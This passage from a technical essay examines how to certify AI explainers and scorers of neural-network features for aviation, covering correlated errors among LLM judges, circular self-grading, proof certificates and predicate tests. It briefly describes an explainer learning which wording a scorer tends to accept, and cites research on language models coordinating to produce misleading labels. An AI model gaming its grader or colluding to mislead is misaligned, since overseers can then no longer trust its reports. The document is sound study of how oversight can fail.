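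Knight and Leveson could find these faults because they compared every program with a separately developed and heavily tested "gold" program. In some earlier experiments, an answer counted as correct if two versions agreed, so any error that both versions shared could have been missed. A labelling pipeline that accepts a label because two models agree on it has the same weakness.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the result, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misrepresenting the experiment. Knight and Leveson had already cautioned that the result might not apply to other programs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that versions fail independently when the software must be extremely reliable. They also consider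 the other arguments for this assumption too weak to make it an axiom.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI programmers. Five agent systems, using many models, wrote 48 programs in three programming languages. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, they would have failed together in about 115 of a million cases, but they failed together in 429. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems.

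Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But the worst groups failed in 419 cases, because two programs with the same fault outvote a third that is correct. A second scorer could likewise help, but less than it would if its errors were independent of the first scorer's.

### Language models that share mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 language models' answers on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Some wrong options are probably more plausible than others, so 33% is a low baseline. Even so, using one model to check another can fail when both favor the same wrong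 answer, whatever the reason.

The more accurate two models were, the more their errors agreed, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures. The researchers also used the answers of one model, the judge, to grade the others. The judge overrated most models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A scorer might misjudge explainers in the same way and penalise the best one for describing a pattern that the scorer fails to detect.

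Choosing a different model as judge does not fully solve this problem. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% compared with 41%).

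This preference extended beyond models from the same family. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In a separate comparison of 130 models, mistakes became more similar as capability increased. Similarity correlated with higher marks, but the study did not show that it caused them.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculate how much evidence several judges provide together. Their judges choose the better of two responses. If n judges have errors with average correlation ρ, their effective number is:

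n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The main group had ten judges, made by giving each of five open-weight models two styles of prompt. Their average correlation was 0.206, so they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Counting every vote as independent can therefore change a conclusion. In up to 28% of comparisons between responses known to be better and worse, a test that did this found a significant difference, while a test that counted each pair of responses once did not.

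Newer models were more accurate, but they shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their average error correlation was 0.56, which reduces three judges to an effective 1.4. For two judges with the same error rate p, the correlation also gives the chance that the second is wrong when the first is:

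P(second wrong | first wrong) = p + ρ(1 − p)

With p = 0.08 and ρ = 0.56, the result is 60%, compared with 8% for independent judges. The 60% figure happens to equal the miss rate in the invented example above, but grading a label is a different task.

The frontier models' errors were almost uncorrelated with those of the weaker open-weight models, with an average correlation of 0.07. Combining six frontier and five open-weight judges raised the effective number of independent judges to 3.8. But on the same 400 pairs, the combined group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone. A weaker scorer may therefore be a worse check on the explainer even if its mistakes are different, because it makes more of them.

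A different kind of tool may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares ordinary language models with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed options and was used in Chen's scoring experiment. The language models made nearly all of the errors that Jev made confidently. The data are not enough to tell whether the cause was shared training, a tendency to read instructions literally, or disagreement among the human raters who supplied the correct answers.

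These experiments with judges all used exam questions, pairs of responses or grading rubrics. They suggest that explainers and scorers are likely to share errors, but do not show how common shared errors are for feature labels.

### One model in both roles

The most direct way to make explanations circular is to use the same model as both explainer and scorer, as Bills and colleagues did with GPT-4 in 2023. The scorer does not see what the explainer saw, but it has the same knowledge and gaps.

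When the same model writes and scores explanations, it may also use words in the same unusual way in both roles. Suppose a model uses "runway edge" for any long, pale line on the ground. As explainer, it gives this label to an atom that responds to runways, canals and farm tracks. As scorer, it applies the label just as broadly and correctly predicts activity on all three. The label scores well but misleads an engineer who takes it literally.

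A similar problem arises when a model explains itself or a closely related model. In *SAEExplainer*, the explainer starts as the instruction-tuned version of the model whose features it describes, partly because a feature's direction has to fit the explainer's own activations. If the original model confuses two concepts, the explainer may confuse them too, and its label will not reveal the confusion.

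A runway detector is less closely related to a language model, but the two could still share a component. Valentin and colleagues used a network pretrained on general images, and an explainer that accepts images might contain the same network. The detector and the explainer could then fail to distinguish roads from runways for the same reason.

Published answers can also link an explainer to its scorer. In the study by Haklay and colleagues, Claude recalled a well-known circuit, which showed that an explainer can have the answer before it runs an experiment. If the scorer draws on the same publication, its agreement adds no evidence. Training can have a similar effect. *SAEExplainer* first trained its explainer to imitate labels from Neuronpedia, treating them as correct, so a comparison with other Neuronpedia labels might partly measure how well the explainer imitates them.

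### Training an explainer on its grades

A company could also use the scorer's grades to improve the explainer. Even without training, selecting labels by their grades can weaken the check. Suppose a feature has no clear pattern, so that every label for it is wrong, and the scorer has a 20% chance of accepting each one. If the explainer writes ten labels and the scorer's errors on them are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Training the explainer on the accepted labels would then make it write more labels like them. It might learn which wording the scorer tends to accept, and the miss rate would rise even though the scorer had not changed.

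The developers of *SAEExplainer* avoid part of this problem by taking the reward from the network under study:

1. The explainer writes several candidate labels for a feature.
2. A second language model writes texts that fit each label.
3. The network processes the texts, and the program records the feature's strongest activation for each label.
4. Training makes the explainer more likely to write the label with the highest activation than one with a lower activation.

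The developers then repeat these steps with the improved explainer. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, the first round raised generative accuracy by 26%. Generative accuracy measures whether texts written from a label activate the feature. Separate scores rose by 20.33 percentage points for describing the feature's inputs and by 5 points for describing its effects. The largest reported gain was in the measure most like the reward, but the other gains suggest that the explainer learned more than how to raise that reward.

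The reward depends only on the strongest activation, so a label can get the full reward without covering everything the feature responds to. In a version for images, "white threshold stripes" would score well because pictures of stripes activate feature 2,117, and the reward would not show that the feature also responds to greenhouses.

Labels that mention many things may also have an advantage, because any one of them can activate the feature. One label named a programming language, a library, a file, a class and two programming concepts. The second model put nearly all of these into one sentence, which activated the feature more strongly than any text stored on Neuronpedia. This result shows that something in the label activates the feature, but not which part.

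### Two models that grade each other

In a crossed design, two models each write labels for the same features and grade both sets. An invented example gives these pass rates:

| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels by model A | 92% | 85% |
| Labels by model B | 83% | 90% |

The models pass 91% of their own labels on average and 84% of each other's. The gap of 7 percentage points could be favouritism, or it could arise because each model interprets its own wording more accurately. Either way, a company could remove this advantage by reporting only the scores each model gives to the other's labels. The company could also compare the two explainers more fairly, since each scorer grades both.

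Suppose engineers check a sample and find that only 75% of each model's labels are correct. The models' grades for their own labels were 16 points too high, and the crossed grades were still 9 points too high. Crossing cannot remove errors that both models make, and the company would not know about the remaining 9-point error without the engineers' check.

Disagreement between the scorers is more informative than agreement. If A accepts a label and B rejects it, at least one of them is wrong, and an engineer can look at that feature first. Kim and colleagues, whose DECODE system compares labels from three explainers, acknowledge that agreement may reflect shared biases. They also cite research in which language models coordinated to produce misleading labels. A crossed design might not detect such coordination if both models took part.

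### Independence in DO-178C

DO-178C's independence requirement concerns who does the work. By analogy, an explainer that grades its own labels would not be independent, while a scorer from another company might be. Using separate suppliers would satisfy the wording of the requirement more easily than its purpose, because one misunderstanding could still affect both the label and its grade. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, students who worked separately still made the same mistakes.

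Aviation does not ask two engineers to prove that their errors are uncorrelated, even though engineers trained at the same university may share misconceptions. A company could therefore fairly object if models were required to be perfectly independent. However, one scorer may grade every label in a dictionary, so a single blind spot can affect hundreds of labels in the same way. A team of engineers would be less likely to repeat one mistake so consistently.

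A company can't qualify an explainer by relying on an unqualified scorer, because any tool that helps qualify another needs qualification too. If a third model checks the scorer, that model also needs qualification, and so on until the company reaches a result that someone verifies or a tool that it can qualify without another model's judgement.

Similar circularity can arise when a model reviews the whole safety argument. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models as reviewers of assurance cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system meets requirements such as safety. These documents can run to hundreds of pages, so automated review could save much work. The models found some problems, but they sometimes invented facts or made comments too general to be useful. The researchers concluded that human reviewers are still necessary.

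A reviewing model could detect that a claim about runway markings lacks supporting evidence, but if it reads only the label "runway edge", it cannot detect that the atom also responds to roads. Yu and colleagues describe a process in which the developer reviews the case and the certification authority then decides whether to accept it. If both used similar models, the second review might miss the same flaws as the first.

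### Human reviewers and outside observations

Human review can be circular too. Engineers who see only the explainer's patches depend on its choice of examples, as the greenhouse case showed. They may also depend on software to select the features they examine, as the reviewers in the study by Kim and colleagues did.

Ranking features by importance can direct reviewers to features that arose by chance in training. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several SAEs on the same network from different random starting points. They ranked the features by how much the network's predictions worsened when they removed each one. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in another SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

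The cause was a single direction that accounted for 97% of the variation in GPT-2's activations. These SAEs limited how many features could be active but did not penalise features for being strongly active, so many combinations of features could rebuild that direction equally well, and each training run found a different one. Removing one of these features upset the balance among the others and damaged GPT-2's predictions, which made the removed feature look important.

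The problem did not affect every network. In two Gemma 2 models, 87% and 92% of the top 50 features recurred. Valentin and colleagues' method for the landing system also limits the number of active atoms without penalising their strengths, so it might have the same weakness if one direction dominates that network's activations. Retraining the dictionary would show whether its most influential atoms return. Reviewers could not find this out by reading examples from the original top 50 alone.

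A retrained dictionary is an outside observation, meaning evidence that does not depend on the explainer's or the scorer's judgement. A loop is harmful only where it includes no such observation. *SAEExplainer* trains the explainer on its own labels, but the network's real activations can show that a label is wrong. If the reward were another model's rating of the label, nothing in the loop could show this.

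The observation must also be able to reveal the error in question. Simulation, detection and fuzzing tests all use recorded activations, but they miss the road mistake at the start of this section because both models misidentify what is in the patches. The runway corners recorded in the landing system's dataset could expose this mistake because neither model produced them. For labels with no such record, someone would have to judge the images without seeing the label or the scores.

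## Who or what can verify the explainer

Formal verification tools pose a similar problem. They are too complex for anyone to inspect fully, yet a company may want their conclusions to count toward certification. One solution is to have the tool produce evidence for each conclusion in a form that a much simpler program can check.

### A small checker for a large tool

A model checker takes a description of a system and tries to establish whether a property holds in every state the system can reach. If the property fails, the tool outputs a sequence of steps that anyone can replay to reproduce the failure. If the property holds, most model checkers output no supporting evidence, as Mebsout and Tinelli point out in *Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers for Infinite-state Systems*, so the user has to trust a complicated program.

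Ordinary qualification can work for a small tool. *Issues, Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools* (Tinelli, 2015) describes the qualification of Alt-Ergo, a program of about 10,000 lines that proves logical formulas, for use by Airbus on the A350. It required two to three person-months, 65 pages of rules and explanation, and about 600 tests, and the work would have to be repeated for any later version. The major programs of this type have 100,000 to 250,000 lines, and Tinelli considers ordinary qualification infeasible for them.

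From 2014 to 2016, NASA, encouraged by the FAA, paid for a study of the problem. According to NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa simulated the qualification of the Kind 2 model checker. The final report, *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* by Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017), also considers whether a company could qualify a small proof checker instead of Kind 2.

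Kind 2 does not need qualification if a qualified program verifies all of its results. This fits the general rule in DO-178C and follows the de Bruijn criterion, which requires that a small, simple program be able to check the proofs a complex tool produces.

Mebsout and Tinelli describe the steps:

1. Kind 2 translates the description of the system into logical formulas and looks for a proof of the property.
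2. If it finds one, it outputs a certificate (k, φ). Here φ is a statement that implies the property, and k is the number of consecutive states the argument uses.
3. A separate program, CVC4, proves that φ holds in the first k states, that it holds in the next state whenever it has held in k states in a row, and that it implies the property.
4. CVC4 writes out these proofs in small steps, and a proof checker confirms that each step follows a listed rule.

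The example is a component with inputs a and b and output c. The output starts at 1, and at each later step it becomes the larger of its previous value and a + b. The property is that c is positive whenever both inputs are. In this case k can be 1 and φ can be the property itself. The property holds at the start because c is 1, and it holds after every later step because c is at least a + b, which is positive if both inputs are. A reader can check this argument without knowing how Kind 2 found it.

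An error in the translation step could still produce a valid proof about the wrong system. Kind 2 therefore compares its translation with one from JKind, a tool that another team wrote in a different programming language, and proves that the two agree about the property. This comparison can miss a defect that both translators share, and Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs sometimes share defects.

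### The cost per claim

A team could instead prove once that the model checker is always right, but the proof would take enormous effort, and the team would have to redo much of it after changing the checker. Certificates need far less preparation, but the team has to generate and check a new one for every claim.

Mebsout and Tinelli tested the method on problems that Kind 2 could solve within five minutes. They could produce and check a proof of the property for about 80% of these problems, and a complete proof that also covered the translation for 60%. Overall, the full process took less than ten times as long as the original verification. Simplifying the certificates helped, and in one case Kind 2 could drop 236 of 243 supporting statements. In Tinelli's trials before this work was complete, verifying one large model took 56 minutes, generating its certificate took another 93 minutes,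 and checking the certificate took almost three hours.

The proof checker has about 5,300 lines of code and relies on 444 lines of rules. But one of those rules accepted any formula without proof, to cover steps that CVC4 could not yet write out. Mebsout and Tinelli expected to phase it out. *Proof Certificates*, in Kind 2's later documentation, explains that proofs still contain such unproved steps, called holes, by default. An optional setting makes the holes smaller, but the proofs become orders of magnitude larger and take longer to check. An applicant would have to justify each kind of hole separately, because the proof checker cannot verify them.

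NASA also funded a parallel study, led by Kestrel Technology, that simulated the qualification of two other formal tools. All these qualifications were simulated, so they are examples of what an applicant could submit, not evidence that an authority would accept it.

### Where labels differ from proofs

Tinelli lists nine things that a user of an ordinary model checker has to trust, including its algorithms, its code and the external tools it calls. Certificates reduce the list to five, but the user still has to trust that the model and the property accurately describe the real system. A proof checker can confirm that c stays positive, but someone still has to decide whether a positive c is what the aircraft needs.

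Checking a feature label is mostly a matter of judgment, because no fixed rules determine whether an atom "responds to runway edges" in the way that the rules of logic determine whether one line of a proof follows from another. A proof also covers every state of the modelled system, while a label describes what usually happens on images that nobody can list in full.

Separating an opaque producer from a simple checker may still be useful. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do this for programs written by a language model. The language model drafts Java code, other software translates the code into formal models, and three conventional verifiers check those models. Each failure becomes a correction request for the next draft. All 15 runs ended with fully verified code, while none of 30 single attempts without this feedback did. The user still has to trust the translation from Java, but not the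 language model.

A label would need a similar translation, from a sentence into something a program can evaluate.

### Turning "runway edge" into a test

Suppose the explainer has labelled an atom in the landing system "runway edge". The dataset records the four corners of the runway in each image, so an engineer can write an explicit rule, called a predicate, that is either true or false for each patch:

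edge(p) = 1 if a line joining the near and far corners on the left or right side crosses patch p, and 0 otherwise

A distant runway may be narrower than a single 16-pixel patch. The patch can then contain both edges and everything between them, so the test could not distinguish an atom for runway edges from one for runways in general. The engineer could avoid this by using only images in which part of the runway is at least 48 pixels wide. Some patches would then show the runway surface without an edge, and an atom for runway edges should be inactive on those.

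Next, the company sets a pass mark before looking at any results. The hypothetical requirement from earlier was 90% in both directions. A program could draw 300 patches that fit the label and 300 on which the atom is active, each from a different image.

The company could allow at most 21 exceptions in each sample of 300, because a label that is right exactly 90% of the time has just under a 5% chance of producing so few. If the limit were 30, a label that is right only 88% of the time would often pass by luck. A label that is right 95% of the time in one direction would pass that half of the test about 95% of the time.

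The images must not include any that supplied examples to the explainer or that the engineer used while writing the predicate. Preferably, they should also come from many airports that are absent from the earlier data, because 300 images from ten airports contain many near-repetitions and are weaker evidence than 300 images from 300 airports. If a label fails and the explainer writes a new one, as in the feedback loop by Wei and colleagues, the new label needs new images too. Otherwise the company could keep revising the label until it happened to fit the old images.

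This test can expose the mistake about country roads from the previous section. If the atom is often active on roads, many patches in the second sample will have no recorded runway edge, and the label will fail. It does not matter that the explainer and scorer share the same confusion, because neither decides which patches fit.

However, if only 5% of the active patches show roads, the label will probably pass. It would meet the 90% requirement but would not support a claim that the atom responds only to runways. If the new images contain no roads, the test cannot show whether the atom responds to them.

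### What remains a matter of judgement

The predicate depends on where the corners are, not on what is visible. If fog hides the left side of the runway, the recorded line still crosses those patches, so edge(p) is still 1. An atom that is inactive there would lose points, although many people would say the patches show no edge. The company could exclude patches hidden by fog, but someone would have to decide how thick the fog must be for a patch to count as hidden.

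If an image shows parallel runways but the dataset records only the one the network is supposed to find, an atom that responds to the edges of both will appear to make mistakes. The engineer should count responses to the second runway as correct if the safety claim is that the network recognises runway edges in general, and as errors if the claim is that it follows the edges of the target runway.

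These decisions are easier to defend if the company makes them before it sees the results. Even then, the test verifies the predicate, not the label "runway edge". One reader might take the label to mean the painted side stripe, another the end of the asphalt, and the two can be several metres apart. The company should therefore submit the predicate with the label, so that the certifier knows what the test verified.

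Some labels are harder to translate into a rule. For "light haze", an engineer could count a patch as hazy if the difference between its brightest and darkest pixels is small. This rule could be evaluated exactly by a program, but it would also count calm water and plain concrete as haze. A second neural network could mark the haze instead, though it might share the explainer's mistakes.

People could also mark the images without seeing the label or the activations. If two engineers mark the same patches separately, their level of agreement would show how precise the word is. If they disagree about 15% of the patches, the company has little basis for claiming that a label is right 90% of the time, and it should write clearer rules or drop the claim.

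### Testing what the feature causes

So far the tests concern only when the atom is active. A claim that the network uses runway edges to locate the runway also needs evidence of an effect. In the landing system, an engineer can calculate the effect of removing an atom exactly, because only the small regression head comes after the patch lists. If an atom has strength s on a patch and direction d, removing it changes the patch's score for a corner from w · z to:

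w · z − s(w · d)

Suppose two neighbouring patches have nearly all the weight for one corner. Their horizontal positions are 100 and 116 pixels, and their scores are 2 and 0. The softmax function gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the estimated position is 101.9. If the runway-edge atom contributes 1.5 to the first score, removing it lowers that score to 0.5. The weights become 0.62 and 0.38, and the estimate moves to 106.0. This shift of 4.1 pixels is about twice the error that already matters in this landing system.

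An engineer could also run the reverse test, adding the atom's direction to a patch beside the runway and checking whether the estimated corner moves towards that patch. Both tests need a comparison, because changing any atom may move the estimate a little. The company could repeat them with other atoms of similar strength and require the runway-edge atom to have a larger effect in a preset share of images.

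The causal test leaves less to interpretation than the first test because its result is a distance in pixels. But it shows only that the atom affects the estimate. If the atom also responds to roads, removing it will still move the estimate, so the company needs both results before it can claim that the network relies on runway edges.

### A bound for the decomposition

Testing individual atoms does not show that the dictionary as a whole captures what the network uses, since the reconstruction error may contain some of it. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) proposes a certificate for this problem in language models.

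They replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and let the rest of the network continue from there. They call the result a proxy. Then they calculate an upper limit on the original network's average loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, in bits:

loss of the original ≤ loss of the restricted proxy + reconstruction gap + Δη + sampling margin

The restricted proxy can use only features that appeared in an earlier calibration run. The reconstruction gap is the average change in loss when the full SAE's output replaces the real activations. η is the share of new inputs that need a feature missing from the calibration run, and Δ is the largest possible difference between two losses. The sampling margin allows for the limited number of test texts.

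For layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, tested on 10,000 short texts, the four terms are about 6.21, 0.92, 0.05 and 0.75 bits, so the limit is about 7.9 bits, with 95% confidence. Guessing every token at random would give a loss of 16.97 bits, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a limit below that as informative.

The amount of calibration text also matters. With an eighth as much, about 25% of the new inputs needed a missing feature, and the limit rose to 12.1 bits.

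The result holds under several assumptions:

- The network and the SAE are fixed before the test.
- The calibration texts are separate from the test texts.
- The test texts are independent samples from the same source as the texts to which the claim applies.
- The loss has a maximum, which the researchers ensure by mixing the network's predictions with random guessing.

The third assumption would be hard to meet for a landing system, because consecutive frames from one approach are not independent, and a test on clear days would not cover fog. In the researchers' trials, a more conservative version of the limit stayed informative when they replaced 15% of the tokens with random ones, but not when the texts were entirely random.

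The limit is also lenient. At layer 30, the SAE version and the original had the same most likely token only 67% of the time, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, fell from 63% to 58%. At layer 4, accuracy fell to 27%. For that layer and three others up to layer 16, no number of test texts could make the conservative limit informative. For a landing system, doing better than random guessing would be far too weak a requirement. The company would need a limit on the error in pixels, based on what the aircraft can tolerate.

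Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal do not claim to show that features are interpretable, and their calculation uses no labels. Randomly shuffling the labels of all 131,072 features would leave the limit at 7.9 bits. Pairing each feature's strength with the wrong direction greatly increased the reconstruction gap, but the researchers point out that a dictionary with no understandable features could be just as sensitive to this change. A company could therefore use such a certificate to argue that its dictionary omits little, but it would still have to test each label separately.

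Testing the original network gives a tighter limit on its loss, about 5.5 bits at the same sample size, so an applicant who only wants to know how well the network performs has no reason to involve the SAE.

### Proofs built from explanations

Researchers have also turned whole explanations into proofs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest number in a short list, then proved minimum accuracies for them. The simplest proof runs the network on every possible list, which is about 16.8 million lists when each has four numbers from 0 to 63.

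An explanation can shorten the proof. If the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to, a program can check those two behaviours from the weights without running the network on every list. The proof assumes the worst case for any part of the network that the explanation leaves out. A poor explanation therefore weakens the guarantee but doesn't make it false, so nobody has to trust the person or model that proposed it.

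Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways to construct such proofs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave stronger guarantees. The main obstacle was that small unexplained errors add up when the proof has to use the worst case for each one.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the method in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Their networks learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. With their new explanation, the researchers could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. Explanations from earlier studies had seemed plausible, but the researchers could not get a useful guarantee from them alone.

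This is the closest that explanations of neural networks have come to the certificates of Kind 2. It requires a task with an exact definition, such as finding the largest number. No formula separates images that show a runway from all others, so a company could not state the property it wanted to prove about its detector. The company could prove something narrower, for example that small changes in brightness never move the estimate by more than two pixels, but that proof would not need a label.

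### Who is responsible for what

DO-330 already divides the work between a tool's developer and its user. MathWorks, for example, sells a kit for its verification tools that contains qualification plans, operational requirements and test cases. The user still has to show that the requirements suit the credit claimed. For labels, a reasonable division might look like this:

| Party | Main responsibility |
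|---|---|
| Tool developer | Deliver an identified version, state its limits and report known problems |
| Applicant | Choose the safety claim, define each predicate and pass mark, and run the tests |
| Independent reviewer | Challenge the definitions, choose or approve the test images, and repeat the checks |
| Authority | Decide whether the claim satisfies an objective and whether the pass marks are strict enough |

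The table does not include the company that trained the underlying language model. That company would probably have no contract with the applicant and no knowledge of the aircraft, so it could not take responsibility for a label. The specialist vendor that packaged the model, or the applicant if there is no vendor, would have to take the developer's role.

The reviewer's work is manageable only if the checks are simple. *Theory-Specific Proof Steps Witnessing Correctness* (2021) sets a useful target for logical solvers, which is that certificates should be simple enough for an auditor to write a checking program in hours or days. The runway-edge predicate would meet this target, because a reviewer could write a second version from the written definition and compare the two on all 12 million patches in the test set. Any disagreement would reveal an error in one program or an ambiguity in the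 definition.

The comparison would not reveal a definition that both sides had accepted by mistake, such as one that ignores the second runway. The reviewer should therefore also look at patches near the boundary of the rule before seeing which ones activate the atom. The authority does not have to check labels itself, but it could ask to see the definitions and pass marks before testing starts, because the applicant could otherwise adjust them to fit the results.

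### Three arrangements

A company that wants to use an explainer could qualify it, qualify a program that checks its labels, or use the labels only as ideas for tests.

| | Qualify the explainer | Qualify a checker | Use labels to suggest tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Error rate in a sample of labels | A test of each label against recorded data | Results of ordinary tests |
| Labels covered | All, within the error rate | Only those with a computable definition | None |
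| To support one claim | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | No qualification |
| To choose the monitor's atoms | TQL-1 at level A, TQL-3 at level C | TQL-5 | Not possible |
| After a change of explainer | Draw and check a new sample | Check any new labels | Nothing to repeat |

The levels for the checker assume that it falls under criterion 3, because it can miss a wrong label but cannot put one into the aircraft. If the company also used the checker's results to drop other tests, the checker would need TQL-4 at level A.

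Qualifying a checker helps most with the monitor. A language model probably cannot supply the evidence for TQL-3, but a short program that compares activations with runway corners could easily meet TQL-5. It could also check all 512 atoms and find any runway-edge atom that the explainer had mislabelled and left off the list. The company would have to use the program only as a checker. If it chose the atoms and wrote the file, it would fall under criterion 1, though a conventional program could at least supply the evidence required.

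Once the predicate exists, the program can measure how well every atom fits "runway edge" without using a label, so the company hardly needs the explainer for this. The explainer is more useful for proposing concepts that nobody thought to define, such as greenhouses or clear sky.

The third arrangement uses this. Suppose the explainer labels an influential atom "clear blue sky". Engineers could render the same flight simulator approaches under clear and overcast skies and compare the errors in pixels. If the median error rises from two pixels to six, they have found a weakness, whether or not the label was accurate. If the error stays the same, they have lost a few hours. The certification credit comes from the tests, for which DO-178C already has objectives.

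The company can use the labels to add tests to the plan but not to remove any, so it must not treat the absence of a suggestion as evidence that a test is unnecessary. If it skips tests in snow because no label mentions snow, it is using unchecked labels to reduce testing, and the explainer falls under criterion 2.

Only this third arrangement seems workable under the present rules. Qualifying a checker, or qualifying the explainer to support a claim about the network, would also require the authority to accept an objective that the labels could satisfy. The advantage of qualifying the explainer is that it could cover labels such as "light haze", for which nobody has a good predicate. But to measure the explainer's error rate, engineers would have to judge those labels by eye, and those are the labels they are most likely to disagree about.
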